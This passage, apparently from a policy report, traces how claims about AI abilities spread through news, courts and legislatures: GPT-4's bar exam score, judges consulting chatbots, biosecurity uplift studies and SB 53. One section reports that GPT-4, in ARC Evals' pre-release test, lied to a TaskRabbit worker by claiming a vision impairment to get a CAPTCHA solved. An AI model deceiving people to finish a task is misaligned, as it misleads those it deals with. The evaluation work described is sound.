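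Roberts left out the model, the score, the date and the percentile. Omitting the percentile made his version more accurate than most of the longer ones, since GPT-4 very probably did pass and the dispute is mainly about its rank. His "apparently" is also one of the few hedges that remained as the claim spread. The report binds no court, but a lawyer who wants a respectable source for the claim can now cite the Chief Justice. Days later, The Nation's *John Roberts Thinks Judges Like Him Are Too Important to Be Replaced*, an article critical of the report, listed the result among the year's news without any hedge.

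| Date | Speaker | Words used | What the wording lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 14, 2023 | OpenAI | "around the top 10% of test takers" | Which test takers |
| March 15, 2023 | Illinois Tech | "scored a 75 percent on the bar exam" | That 75 percent was for multiple choice only |
| March 15, 2023 | Sloan, Reuters | "enough to be admitted to practice law in most states" | The other conditions for admission |
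| March 2023 | ABA Journal | "Latest version of ChatGPT aces bar exam" | The difference between GPT-4 and the free product |
| 2023 | Courthouse News | "passed the Uniform Bar Exam" | That researchers simulated the exam and graded the essays |
| Undated | Casetext promotion on JD Supra | "didn't just pass the bar exam—it scored in the 90th percentile" | The comparison group, and the word "approaching" |
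| Undated | Enjuris | "scored better than 90 percent of lawyers" | That many test takers fail and never become lawyers |
| Summer 2023 | Oranje | "a score on the Multistate Bar Examination in the 90th percentile" | That the percentile was for the whole exam |
| December 31, 2023 | Roberts | AI "apparently" can "even pass the bar exam" | The model, the score and the date |
| January 2024 | The Nation | "One program passed the multistate bar exam" | The written half of the exam |

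### Congress and the states

The claim seems to appear rarely in legislative and judicial records. A few web searches for congressional hearings, Congressional Research Service reports, state resolutions, briefs and court opinions found none that repeats the bar exam result. These searches were too limited to show that none exists, particularly because many filings are available only in paid databases. Complaints may be more likely to include it, since plaintiffs such as the insurer Nippon Life, which is suing OpenAI, have reason to quote what AI companies claim about their products.

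In Congress, demonstrations took the place of benchmark scores. *Transcript* (Hendrix, 2023) reproduces a Senate hearing held on May 16, 2023. Senator Richard Blumenthal opened it by playing a clone of his own voice reading remarks that ChatGPT had written, and he called the chatbot's "apparent reasoning" impressive. Senator Dick Durbin marvelled that software could turn a website sketched on a napkin into working code. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, testified that GPT-4 was more likely to answer truthfully and refuse harmful requests than any other widely deployed model of similar capability, but he gave no figures. Neither the senators nor Altman mentioned the bar exam in their opening statements. A demonstration persuades without a score, but the audience sees one success that somebody chose to show and cannot tell how often the same request fails.

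The Congressional Research Service, which briefs members of Congress, discussed AI capabilities in more general terms in an August 2023 overview. *Artificial Intelligence* (Harris, 2023) describes text generators as "increasingly capable of performing a broad range of tasks" and quotes Stanford University's AI Index on models that beat earlier systems on many benchmarks. Its account of recent advances doesn't mention any exam.

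The bar exam result may have indirectly influenced one state resolution. A California resolution of May 2023, reproduced by CalMatters (2023), urged the federal government to halt the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. One of its recitals is that AI systems "are now becoming human-competitive at general tasks". That sentence, like much of the resolution, comes almost word for word from an open letter published in March by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from technology. The letter's note to that sentence cites OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report*, which gives the bar exam result in its opening paragraph. The resolution has no notes, so a legislator reading it could not have traced the statement to test scores. It died in committee.

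### Errors in the correction

Martínez's paper appeared in a journal on March 30, 2024, and the press covered it widely. Some of the coverage introduced new errors. Tech Brew (2024) reported that the paper giving the score of 297 came out before OpenAI's report, but Katz and colleagues had posted it a day after GPT-4's launch. Fast Company Middle East reported that Katz and colleagues had given no percentile, although a footnote in their first version did. *Why ChatGPT-4's Score on the Bar Exam May Not Be So Impressive* (Alexander, 2024), written for the New York State Bar Association, credited OpenAI with announcing that the chatbot finished the test "in just six minutes". The researchers had given GPT-4 the exam in pieces, so there was no single sitting to time.

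The largest error is in Live Science's *GPT-4 didn't ace the bar exam after all, MIT research suggests*, which puts GPT-4 at the 48th percentile of first-time test takers overall and the 15th on the essays. Those are Martínez's estimates for candidates who passed. His estimates for first-time takers are the 62nd and the 42nd. His abstract gives the two sets of estimates in consecutive sentences, and the article seems to have joined the label from one sentence to the numbers in the next.

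Live Science also reported that GPT-4 reached the top 10 percent only against "repeat test takers", but the February chart behind that figure includes many first-timers too. The original claim was overstated, but all these mistakes make GPT-4 look worse, so the story overstated the case against the claim. When Live Science asked OpenAI about Martínez's findings, a spokesperson pointed to the line in the technical report stating that Casetext and Stanford's CodeX center had run the exam, but that line doesn't explain the percentile.

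### Press releases and untested facts

Researchers have measured a similar drift in health news. In *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases*, Petroc Sumner and colleagues (2014) compared 462 press releases from 20 leading British universities, all issued in 2011, with the journal articles behind them and with 668 news stories on the same research. They looked for three kinds of exaggeration: advice to readers that went beyond the article, claims of cause where the article had found only a correlation, and conclusions about people from research on animals.

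| Type of exaggeration | Press releases that had it | News stories that had it when the release did | News stories that had it when the release did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice to readers | 40% | 58% | 17% |
| Cause from correlation | 33% | 81% | 18% |
| Animals to people | 36% | 86% | 10% |

Much of the exaggeration in the news was therefore already in the release. Sumner's team found little evidence that exaggerated releases won more coverage, so press offices would probably lose nothing by being careful. But the study is observational, so it cannot prove that journalists copied the exaggeration. Some might have drawn the same exaggerated conclusions from the journal article alone.

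The bar exam fits this pattern only partly. The false "75 percent on the bar exam" was in a university release but not in the Reuters or ABA Journal stories, which evidently drew on the paper. The 90th percentile, which OpenAI, Casetext and the university all promoted, appeared nearly everywhere. Sumner's method would also have missed the main fault, because it treats the research article as the baseline and the fault was already in the research documents. OpenAI's technical report used the vague term "test takers", and a footnote by Katz and colleagues referred to a percentile chart without naming it. A journalist could have reported both documents accurately and still misled readers about GPT-4's rank.

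Unchecked factual claims can also enter court opinions through amicus briefs, which people and groups outside a case file to advise the court. In *The Trouble with Amicus Facts* (2014), Allison Orr Larsen, a law professor at William & Mary, examined the occasions from 2008 to 2013 when a Supreme Court justice cited such a brief for a general fact about the world. She found that the justices did this routinely and often treated the brief itself as the authority, without going back to the study it cited. Some of the factual support was thin, and some came from the groups that filed the briefs. Because these briefs arrive after the trial, the other side has no chance to cross-examine a witness about their claims. Larsen's earlier article, *Confronting Supreme Court Fact Finding* (2012), collected more than 100 factual sources in the Court's opinions that appeared in none of the briefs, which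 means the justices or their clerks had found them themselves.

A claim such as "AI can pass the bar exam" would easily reach a court through a brief or a judge's own research, because the rules of evidence don't apply to it as a legislative fact and its source looks respectable. Larsen's critics could reply that judges have to learn about the world somehow, and that a public brief, which the other side can answer, is better than a private search. That is a fair defence of briefs, but it is weaker for facts that a judge finds alone. Some judges have since gone further and consulted chatbots themselves.

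### Lawyers who trusted a chatbot

The best-known case of misplaced trust in a chatbot is *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a passenger's injury suit against an airline in federal court in Manhattan. The passenger's lawyer, Steven Schwartz, used ChatGPT for legal research and cited court decisions that it had invented. He had asked ChatGPT whether the cases were real, and it had answered that they were. At a hearing in June 2023, Schwartz said he had "falsely assumed" the site was "like, a super search engine" and had not known that it could make up cases (Fortune, 2023).

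Schwartz mistook ChatGPT for a kind of search engine. A search engine can miss a case or rank a poor one first, but the documents it lists normally exist. A language model generates text that resembles its training data, so it can invent a citation that looks exactly like a real one. The bar exam claim did not cause his mistake, because the brief reached the court on March 1, 2023, two weeks before OpenAI launched GPT-4. The claim could hardly have corrected the mistake either, since the exam does not ask candidates to find and cite real decisions.

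Judge Kevin Castel fined Schwartz, his colleague Peter LoDuca and their firm $5,000 on June 22. According to ABA Journal's *Lawyers who 'doubled down' and defended ChatGPT's fake cases must pay $5K*, he also ordered them to write to every judge the brief had falsely named as the author of an opinion. Castel wrote that lawyers may properly use reliable AI tools, but he punished them for failing to check the cases and for defending the fake ones after the other side had pointed them out.

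In *J.G. v. New York City Department of Education* (2024), the Cuddy Law Firm cited ChatGPT-4 as a "cross-check" to support its hourly rates. The firm had won a special education case for a child with disabilities and asked the city to pay its fees, more than $113,000 plus interest, according to Bloomberg Law's *Lawyers Use ChatGPT to Add Up Fees, Judge Faults Their Math* (2024). Judge Paul Engelmayer called the firm's reliance on ChatGPT "utterly and unusually unpersuasive", as quoted in ABA Journal's *Use of ChatGPT to support fee bid is 'utterly and unusually unpersuasive'*, and cut the request by about half.

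Engelmayer cited ChatGPT's reputation for errors, and he also objected that the firm had not told him what information the model's answer rested on, whether any of it was invented, or whether the model had taken account of the rates that judges in the district had already approved. An expert witness on legal fees would have had to answer all of these questions. He advised the firm to leave ChatGPT out of future fee applications unless the tool became far more reliable.

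Fines have not stopped lawyers from filing false citations produced by AI. In August 2025, *AI in the courts* (Ehrlich, 2025) listed what seemed to be the most expensive sanction up to then, in *Lacey v. State Farm*, where a retired judge acting for a federal court in California ordered lawyers to pay about $31,000. The lawyers had prepared a brief with several AI tools, including CoCounsel, the product that Casetext had promoted with the bar exam result. The order does not establish which tool produced the false citations. The judge admitted that the invented authorities had persuaded him, or at least intrigued him, until he tried to look them up.

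### Judges who asked one

Live Science ended its article by noting that a federal appeals judge had just suggested using AI to interpret legal texts. The judge was almost certainly Kevin Newsom of the Eleventh Circuit, writing in *Snell v. United Specialty Insurance Company* in May 2024. James Snell, a landscaper, had installed an in-ground trampoline on which a child was hurt. His insurance covered landscaping, but his insurer refused to defend him, arguing that installing a trampoline was not landscaping. The court ruled for the insurer for a different reason. Snell had said in his insurance application, which Alabama law made part of the policy, that he did no work on recreational equipment.

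The meaning of "landscaping" therefore no longer affected the result, but Newsom wrote a separate opinion about it. He had asked ChatGPT for the word's ordinary meaning and whether it covered installing an in-ground trampoline. ChatGPT and Google's chatbot both answered that it did. Many American judges hold that a legal text means what an ordinary reader would take it to mean, and they usually consult dictionaries to find that meaning. Newsom proposed that they also consider language models, because the models are trained on an enormous amount of everyday writing, can take context into account and cost little to use. He also warned that models produce false information and underrepresent people who write little online, and that a lawyer could reword the question until the answer suited the client.

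Newsom's argument rests on how developers build the models. He presented no test of how well their answers match what ordinary people mean, which is a problem of construct validity. Training on everyday writing is a reason to expect a model to reflect ordinary usage, but developers then train it further to be helpful and agreeable, which may change its answers. He offered the idea tentatively, and the outcome of the case did not depend on it.

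Newsom took one of these worries further in *United States v. Deleon* (September 2024). The defendant had robbed a store at gunpoint, and the court had to decide whether pointing a gun at the cashier had "physically restrained" him, which called for a longer sentence. The court held that it had, following its own precedent. Newsom asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini the same question about the phrase's ordinary meaning ten times each. The thirty answers differed in length and detail but shared a core meaning, the use of physical force or of some object or barrier to limit a person's movement. He found the small differences reassuring, because thirty people's answers would also have varied a little. He added that dictionaries define single words, so a chatbot may be more useful for a phrase.

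A chatbot's answer bore more directly on the facts of the case in *Ross v. United States*, which the District of Columbia's highest court decided in February 2025. A trial judge had convicted a woman of cruelty to animals for leaving her dog in a car for more than an hour, with the windows slightly open, on a day of about 98 degrees Fahrenheit. Two of the three appeals judges reversed the conviction because the prosecution had not proved that the dog suffered. Judge Joshua Deahl dissented, arguing that the danger was common knowledge and reporting as support that ChatGPT had called such treatment extremely harmful. He had also asked it about the facts of an earlier case, in which a dog was left out in the cold, and got a more equivocal answer. Judge John Howard, who was in the majority, wrote separately to urge caution about judges' use of AI because of concerns about privacy, reliability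 and bias.

Deahl's use of the chatbot raises a harder problem than Newsom's because the prosecution had to prove its case beyond a reasonable doubt. The prosecution needs no expert if everyone knows that a hot car harms a dog. But a model's answer shows at most what people have written, much of it by veterinarians, so it is weak evidence of what everyone knows. The defence also had no chance to challenge the chatbot's answer at trial.

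### Do models give stable answers about words?

In *Asking GPT for the Ordinary Meaning of Statutory Terms*, Christoph Engel and Richard McAdams (2024) compared GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers with people's on what counts as a "vehicle" under a rule that bans vehicles from a park, a classic puzzle of legal philosophy. An earlier survey had asked more than 2,800 English speakers whether the word covers a bus, a bicycle, a skateboard and other objects. Engel and McAdams put the same questions to the model, running each prompt 100 times to get a spread of answers like a survey's. Some prompts failed, and the best one asked the model what it believed and had it answer on a graded scale.

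Engel and McAdams concluded that models have promise and that lawyers should be cautious. But they could tell which prompt worked because they already had the survey. A judge who asks a chatbot about "physically restrained" usually has no survey to compare the answer with, and a judge who had one would have little reason to ask the chatbot.

Jonathan Choi's *Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models Are Unreliable Judges* (2025) found that models' judgments on legal interpretation changed a great deal with the wording of the prompt, the choice of model, and the method for turning the model's output into a yes or no. Choi also surveyed people and found that leading models did not accurately match their sense of ordinary meaning. His evidence suggests this is partly because developers train models further after the models have learned from ordinary text. That weakens Newsom's main argument, since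 the chatbots that judges use have all had this further training.

Abhishek Purushothama and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion in *Not Ready for the Bench*. They asked models whether a legal text covered a given set of facts and varied the format of the question. The same model could give very different answers about the same facts when the format changed. The models' agreement with human judgments was weak to moderate and varied widely by model and format.

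These findings are compatible with the thirty similar answers in *Deleon*, because Newsom repeated one question in the same words, which measures how much a model's answers vary by chance. Choi and Purushothama's team changed the wording, as happens in a lawsuit, where each side will prefer its own. A judge could run one side's prompt a hundred times, get nearly the same answer every time, and still get a different answer from the other side's prompt.

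All three experiments used models that have since been replaced, and current systems may well be more consistent. But greater ability would not necessarily bring their answers closer to those of ordinary speakers. A model that reasons like a good lawyer might give the same careful answer to every version of a question and still disagree with most people. To check whether newer models match ordinary speakers, researchers would have to repeat the human surveys alongside each new model, using the kinds of phrases that courts dispute.

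## Claims about dangerous abilities before legislatures, 2023 to 2025

Lawmakers took the bar exam result as a sign that AI was improving quickly, and claims about dangerous abilities gave them a reason to act. Between 2023 and 2025, lawmakers in Washington and Sacramento heard that GPT-4 had lied to a person to get past a security check, that chatbots could help untrained people develop pandemic viruses, and that AI models outperformed expert virologists. Each claim was based on a real test, but the test was narrower than the claim lawmakers heard.

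### GPT-4 and the TaskRabbit worker

Before releasing GPT-4, OpenAI let ARC Evals, an outside testing group that later renamed itself METR, look for signs that the model could gather resources and operate without human help. One trial involved a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out automated programs.

OpenAI summarised the trial in GPT-4's system card, and Boing Boing (2023) reprinted the steps two days after the launch. GPT-4 asked a worker on TaskRabbit, a site where people hire others for odd jobs, to solve a CAPTCHA. The worker asked whether it was a robot. "When prompted to reason out loud", the model wrote that it should hide that it was a robot and make up an excuse. It told the worker that it had a vision impairment, and the worker sent the answer.

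The testers later published the full log as ARC Evals' *The TaskRabbit example*, which shows how much people contributed:

- The opening prompt told GPT-4 that it could not solve CAPTCHAs and that its task was to hire a person to open an account with a CAPTCHA-solving service.
- The testers supplied the TaskRabbit account, a false name and a debit card with $250 on it.
- GPT-4 had no way to use a browser, so a researcher carried out its typed commands and was lenient when they were unclear.
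- When GPT-4 met another CAPTCHA at the service's login page, it proposed passing the puzzle to a copy of itself. The researcher replaced that line with one pointing out that the worker could solve CAPTCHAs.

GPT-4 planned to make up an excuse and wrote the excuse itself, without being told to lie. By the time it submitted the worker's last answer, the CAPTCHA had expired, and the researcher ended the test. GPT-4 never got into the account. ARC Evals explained that it had let people help with trivial obstacles to explore abilities "just beyond the reach of current models", and that it had since stopped allowing such help.

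The press mostly worked from the system card, the only source at first. Vice quoted its description directly. Gizmodo's *ChatGPT Can Lie on TaskRabbit* wrongly described the model as posing as a blind TaskRabbit worker, when it was the customer. The blog essay *Modern-day Ghost Stories* quotes a later retelling in which the hiring and the lie are "maybe most frightening" among the behaviours OpenAI found.

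The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell published a correction in June 2023. After reading ARC's own description of the trial, she concluded that people had given GPT-4 far more direction than the system card or the news stories implied. Another essay, *How the Alignment Research Center Maligned GPT-4*, pointed to the debit card and argued that very few people had read the full log. Defenders of the original story reply that the lie was the model's own idea. The log is good evidence that GPT-4 would deceive a stranger to complete an assigned task, but poor evidence that it could have planned or finished the task alone.

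The story reached California's legislature two years later, in a briefing for members on SB 53, a bill on the safety of the most advanced AI models. Staff of the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote in *SB 53* (2025), prepared for a September 11 hearing, that GPT-4 "attempted to hire a human on TaskRabbit in order to evade a CAPTCHA". They cited the system card but left out the testers' help. They also offered the story as an example of AI evading human oversight, although the testers had assigned the task and were watching, and the person GPT-4 deceived had no oversight role. The staff did add that such behaviour had occurred in research settings and that experts disagree considerably about the risk.

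### The MIT classroom exercise

*Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* (Soice, Rocha and colleagues, June 2023) describes an exercise from a course at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Students without scientific training, along with some instructors, formed three groups of three or four. Each group had an hour to find out whether chatbots could help a non-expert cause a pandemic. They could ask GPT-4 up to 25 questions and also used several other chatbots. They reported that the chatbots had named four known pathogens and pointed the groups to relevant published material.

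Soice and colleagues described their work as a qualitative exercise without detailed records, "not a rigorous set of pre-registered experiments". Nobody did any laboratory work. The groups could use search engines on their own devices alongside the chatbots, and no group used a search engine alone, so the exercise could not measure uplift, meaning how much better people do with AI than with other tools. The researchers also wrote that chatbots "cannot yet walk non-experts through the process" of reliably causing a pandemic, but their summary was much stronger, warning that AI "threatens to allow people without laboratory training" to obtain and release dangerous viruses.

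Senators Edward Markey and Ted Budd used the exercise the following month. On July 18, they introduced one bill to require a federal health official to assess the biological and chemical risks of AI, and another to require the health secretary to write a strategy for dealing with them (Office of Senator Edward Markey, 2023). The background note in the Office of Senator Ted Budd's *Budd, Markey Introduce Bipartisan Bills to Prepare for AI Threats* describes a study "conducted by students" which found that chatbots "can help people without laboratory training to develop viruses". That wording closely follows the paper's summary, but it replaces "threatens to allow" with "can help" and turns a warning about obtaining viruses into a finding about developing them.

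Both bills died. Budd and Markey reintroduced the strategy bill in February 2025, and *Budd, Markey Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Prepare for AI Public Health Threats* (Office of Senator Ted Budd, 2025) repeats the sentence about MIT unchanged. Both notes also cite a 2019 study in *Nature Machine Intelligence* on AI-designed chemical weapons. That study almost certainly appeared in 2022, the date given in the California committee's footnotes. By early 2025, researchers had run controlled studies of the question the MIT exercise had raised, but Budd's office mentioned none of them.

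The senators' bills required only assessment and planning, and a weak study can still be a good reason to order a better one. The California staff used the same exercise to support a bill that put duties on companies. Their paragraph on biological weapons cites only the MIT paper. They wrote that the chatbots "generated detailed protocols", but Soice and colleagues had reported that the chatbots identified existing ones. The staff also wrote that the chatbots gave advice on dispersing pathogens, which the paper does not report. They hedged the danger itself, writing that AI could enable untrained attackers "at least in theory".

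### The Virology Capabilities Test

The virology claim is based on much better measurement. In April 2025, researchers at the pandemic-prevention nonprofit SecureBio, the Center for AI Safety, MIT's Media Lab and the Brazilian university UFABC released the Virology Capabilities Test, a benchmark of 322 questions, many with images, about practical problems in virology laboratories. According to eWeek, expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1 percent, and OpenAI's o3 model scored 43.8 percent. o3 did better than 94 percent of the experts, each of whom had answered questions in their own specialty.

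This percentile is more informative than GPT-4's on the bar exam because the researchers named the comparison group and chose a relevant one. But o3 still got more than half the questions wrong, and the test involved no laboratory work. Novices did not take part, so the test did not measure how much a novice would gain from using o3.

News coverage blurred the distinction between answering questions and doing laboratory work. *New Lab Partner* (Chow, 2025), an article in TIME, reported the researchers' claim as AI outperforming virologists at "problem-solving in wet labs". The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) logged the test result as a plausible risk of harm in its public record of AI incidents and hazards, with a summary that it labels as AI-generated (OECD, *AI Outperforms Virologists, Raising Bioweapon Concerns*, 2025).

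*LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks* (Justen, 2025), a separate study, found a similar gap between models and experts. It ran 27 models ten times each on eight biology benchmarks, and o3 scored about twice as high as expert virologists on the virology questions that need no images. Developers still use this easier-to-run subset. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) warns readers not to treat Beam's text-only result as a result on the complete test, since 172 of the 279 questions in its version require images.

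The most influential retelling left out the test. Governor Gavin Newsom of California asked three scholars to advise him after he vetoed an earlier AI safety bill in 2024. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Li, Cuéllar and Chayes (2025) wrote that o3 "outperforms 94% of expert virologists". A reader cannot tell whether o3 answered questions better, ran experiments better or made better judgments about patients. Earlier in the report, they had warned that exams designed for people may be a poor guide to what models can do in practice.

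A House subcommittee heard a more careful version on December 17, 2025, when the physician Pannu (2025) testified in *Examining Biosecurity at the Intersection of AI and Biology* that a benchmark of virology knowledge "shows that some LLMs now outperform expert virologists". She named the test, said what it covered, and described other biology benchmarks on which models still fell short. She did not mention that the experts had been tested within their own specialties, which would have made the result more impressive. According to the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *O&I Subcommittee Holds Hearing on AI and Biotechnology*, Representative Diana Harshbarger raised the "digital to physical barrier", the gap between getting information from a computer and using it in a laboratory.

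### What the uplift studies measured

To measure uplift, researchers need a comparison group that does the same task without AI. RAND, a policy research organisation, published an early study of this kind by Christopher Mouton, Caleb Lucas and Ella Guest in January 2024, and OpenAI published one a few days later. Anthropic reported a trial when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Two more studies appeared in February 2026. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* covered computer-based tasks, and *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, by Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, reported a laboratory trial.

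| Study | Participants | Task | Result with AI, compared with the internet alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND, 2024 | 12 main teams of three | Write a plan for a hypothetical attack, which experts then graded | No statistically significant difference |
| OpenAI, 2024 | 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students | Answer research questions in writing | Accuracy up 0.88 points out of 10 for the biologists and 0.25 for the students, neither significant |
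| Anthropic, 2025 | Small groups | Write a plan, which graders then scored | Scores about 2.5 times as high with Claude Opus 4 |
| *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, 2026 | Novices | Biology tasks on a computer | 4.16 times as accurate |
| Hong and colleagues, 2026 | 153 novices | Eight weeks of laboratory work | 5.2 percent finished the core tasks, against 6.6 percent |

The first four studies measured written answers or work on a computer. They suggest that uplift on such tasks grew as models improved, but each team used its own tasks and scoring, so the numbers do not form a single trend line. OpenAI noted that its null result depended on a statistical correction for making many comparisons at once, without which the biologists' gain would have been significant. After its 2025 trial, Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 needed stronger safeguards, so it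 added them.

Hong and colleagues ran the largest laboratory trial of this kind so far. They recruited people in the Boston area with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly assigned them to use the internet alone or the internet plus AI models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI with the companies' safety filters off. One of the models was o3, which had beaten 94 percent of the virologists on the virology test. Participants worked without guidance for up to 39 four-hour sessions on tasks that model parts of virus production, and the final product was a harmless one that researchers commonly use. The staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

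Of the 77 people with AI, 4 finished the core sequence, compared with 5 of the 76 without it. In the AI group, 69 percent succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55 percent in the other group, and the AI group got further on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. After seeing the results, Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI made a typical task about 1.4 times as likely to succeed, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

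The trial is weak evidence that AI gave no help. So few people finished that it had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success on the core tasks. The researchers had planned for completion rates of 19 percent without AI and 40 percent with it, and expert forecasters had also expected far more people to finish. The trial makes very large effects unlikely, at least for novices using mid-2025 models. Hong and colleagues caution that their estimate may be unsuitable as a worst case, because models and users' skills keep improving.

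### Why a high score may add little in the laboratory

The virologists who write test questions include the details that matter. A novice whose experiment has failed may not know which details to report, and may not recognise a wrong answer. Hong and colleagues found that, on the hardest task, novices with AI ordered their materials sooner but chose the right ones about as often as novices without it, because the models often gave them incorrect information.

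Much laboratory skill is also physical or visual, and people learn it by watching and practising. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. The AI group grew less confident between the second and eighth weeks that the models were helping, while the internet group grew more convinced that AI would have helped them. Four in ten people in the AI group never uploaded an image, although image questions make up much of the virology test. Heavy users of the models did no better at growing cells than light users.

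Help with one stage of a project also raises the overall success rate only slightly if most people fail at another stage. Suppose a project has two stages, and AI raises the success rate on the first from 55 to 69 percent, as it did for growing cells in the trial. If only 10 percent of those who pass the first stage complete the second, the overall rate rises from 5.5 to 6.9 percent. Among 77 people, that is about one more success, too few to distinguish from chance in a trial of this size. By the same arithmetic, a future model that helped with the hardest stage would raise the overall rate a great deal, which is a reason for concern.

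### The record in Sacramento and Albany

California's SB 1047, introduced in 2024, would have required developers of the largest models to take precautions against catastrophic harm. Its findings included a warning that future AI might help create weapons of mass destruction, but cited no test. The Senate passed the bill 32 to 1. The staff analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 1047* (2024), then opened with a letter from current and former employees of AI companies who warned of risks up to human extinction. The writers knew the technology well, but their letter gave legislators no measurement to check.

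Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. He accepted that the state should not wait for a catastrophe, but objected to a solution without "an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities". Lack of evidence was also the main objection to the bill's successor, SB 53. In a July 2025 briefing, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection summarised critics as arguing that the evidence was too limited to justify regulation and that early rules could stifle innovation. Two industry groups, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, opposed SB 53 outright, and several trade associations opposed it unless it was amended.

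The staff answered with a passage from the *International AI Safety Report*, a review by about 100 experts, that describes an "evidence dilemma". Rules based on limited evidence may prove useless, but waiting for better evidence may leave no time to act. Li, Cuéllar and Chayes relied on the same passage and proposed that lawmakers focus on marginal risk, the danger AI adds beyond older tools such as search engines. Li had publicly opposed SB 1047, so supporters of regulation had not simply picked experts who agreed with them.

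The bar exam result also appears in the SB 53 record. Both of the committee's 2025 briefings include the sentence "In 2023, GPT-4 passed the bar exam", with a footnote to Stanford Law School's interview with Pablo Arredondo, whose company sold a legal assistant built on GPT-4. In the next sentence, the staff claimed that chatbots "readily pass for educated adults, licensed professionals" and various other kinds of people. They cited no test of whether chatbots can pass for professionals, which is a different ability from passing a professional exam.

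Committee hearings gave opponents little chance to challenge these claims. At the September 11 hearing, after late amendments, the chair allowed each side two witnesses, with two minutes each, according to CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025). In a trial, a party could have spent hours cross-examining an expert about the TaskRabbit log. But committee members also learn from written submissions, private meetings and negotiations over the text, and the industry's objections did change the bill. Its author dropped independent audits and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

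One change added a kind of uplift test. The final definition of catastrophic risk excludes information that a model provides if people can find it in substantially similar form elsewhere. The MIT exercise could not have shown whether people could find similar information without a model, because it had no comparison group.

The Senate approved the final version 29 to 8 (LegiScan, *CA SB53*, 2025), and Newsom signed it on September 29. The law's findings credit the governor's working group and name no benchmark (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025). The California Governor's Office (2025) also said that the law built on the group's report. A lawyer who wanted the tests behind the findings would have to go to that report, where the virology result appears without its conditions.

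New York's legislature had passed a similar bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* described New York as still considering its own law when Newsom signed SB 53. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December, after negotiating amendments that brought it close to the California law and removed a ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. New York thus adopted much of California's compromise, which requires companies to disclose what they know about the risks but does not settle how large those risks are.

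### How much proof courts ask of a legislature

Under *FCC v. Beach Communications*, an ordinary economic law needs no evidence behind it and can even survive evidence against it. Minnesota once banned plastic throwaway milk containers, partly to save energy and reduce waste. A state trial court found from the evidence that the ban would probably make both problems worse. In *Minnesota v. Clover Leaf Creamery* (1981), the Supreme Court upheld the ban anyway, because lawmakers could rationally have believed that it would help. A challenger must show that nobody could reasonably have believed the facts behind the law, not just that they were probably wrong. Under that test, the errors in the California briefings would make no difference.

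Courts demand more evidence when a law restricts speech. In 1992 Congress required cable companies to carry local broadcast stations, after finding that many stations would otherwise fail. In *Turner Broadcasting v. FCC* (1994) the Supreme Court did not simply accept that finding, because the law limited the companies' choice of programmes. Justice Kennedy wrote that the government must show harms that are "real, not merely conjectural", and the Court sent the case back for more evidence. After 18 months of further fact-finding, the Court upheld the law by five votes to four in 1997. Even then, it asked only whether Congress had drawn reasonable inferences from substantial evidence, not whether the stations were in danger.

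Courts apply the strictest review to laws that restrict speech because of its content. California relied on psychological research to ban the sale of violent video games to children, and the Supreme Court struck down the ban in *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011). Justice Scalia objected that the studies showed correlation rather than cause, and that some measured trivial effects, such as children making louder noises just after playing. This objection concerned construct validity, although he did not use the term. He also held that the state, not the game makers, had to bear the risk of uncertain evidence.

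SB 53 could fall under any of these standards. Most of it regulates business conduct, but it also requires companies to publish documents about risk, and the First Amendment limits compelled speech as well as censorship. Courts are fairly lenient about purely factual disclosures that businesses make about their own products. In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), however, the Supreme Court rejected a California notice requirement for pregnancy centres because the state's justification was "purely hypothetical". In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court applied the strictest review to a California law that required social media companies to report on how they moderate content.

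If a court did ask for substantial evidence, the MIT exercise would be weak support for California because it had no control group, and opponents could cite the trial by Hong and colleagues, which appeared after the law passed. The companies' own statements would probably help the state most. Li, Cuéllar and Chayes quote OpenAI's warning in April 2025 that its models were "on the cusp of being able to meaningfully help novices" create known biological threats. A developer that had published such a warning about its own product would find it hard to argue that the risk was conjectural.

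## Capability claims treated as advertising

A company that quotes a test result to sell a product must check the result and have evidence for it before making the claim, whereas a California legislator could repeat the virology result with no duty to check it. Since 2024 the FTC has applied this rule to a chatbot sold as a lawyer and to an AI-text detector. The Texas attorney general has used state consumer law against a company that sells AI summaries to hospitals.

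### How the FTC tests a claim

Under a policy the FTC adopted in 1983, a claim is deceptive if it is material and likely to mislead consumers who act reasonably. The agency first works out what the advertisement conveys, including by implication. If the seller is addressing a particular group, such as lawyers, the agency asks how a reasonable member of that group would understand the claim. A claim is material if it is likely to affect the decision to buy or use the product. The FTC presumes that express claims are material, since sellers seldom advertise things that buyers don't care about. The agency then asks what evidence the seller had when it made the claim.

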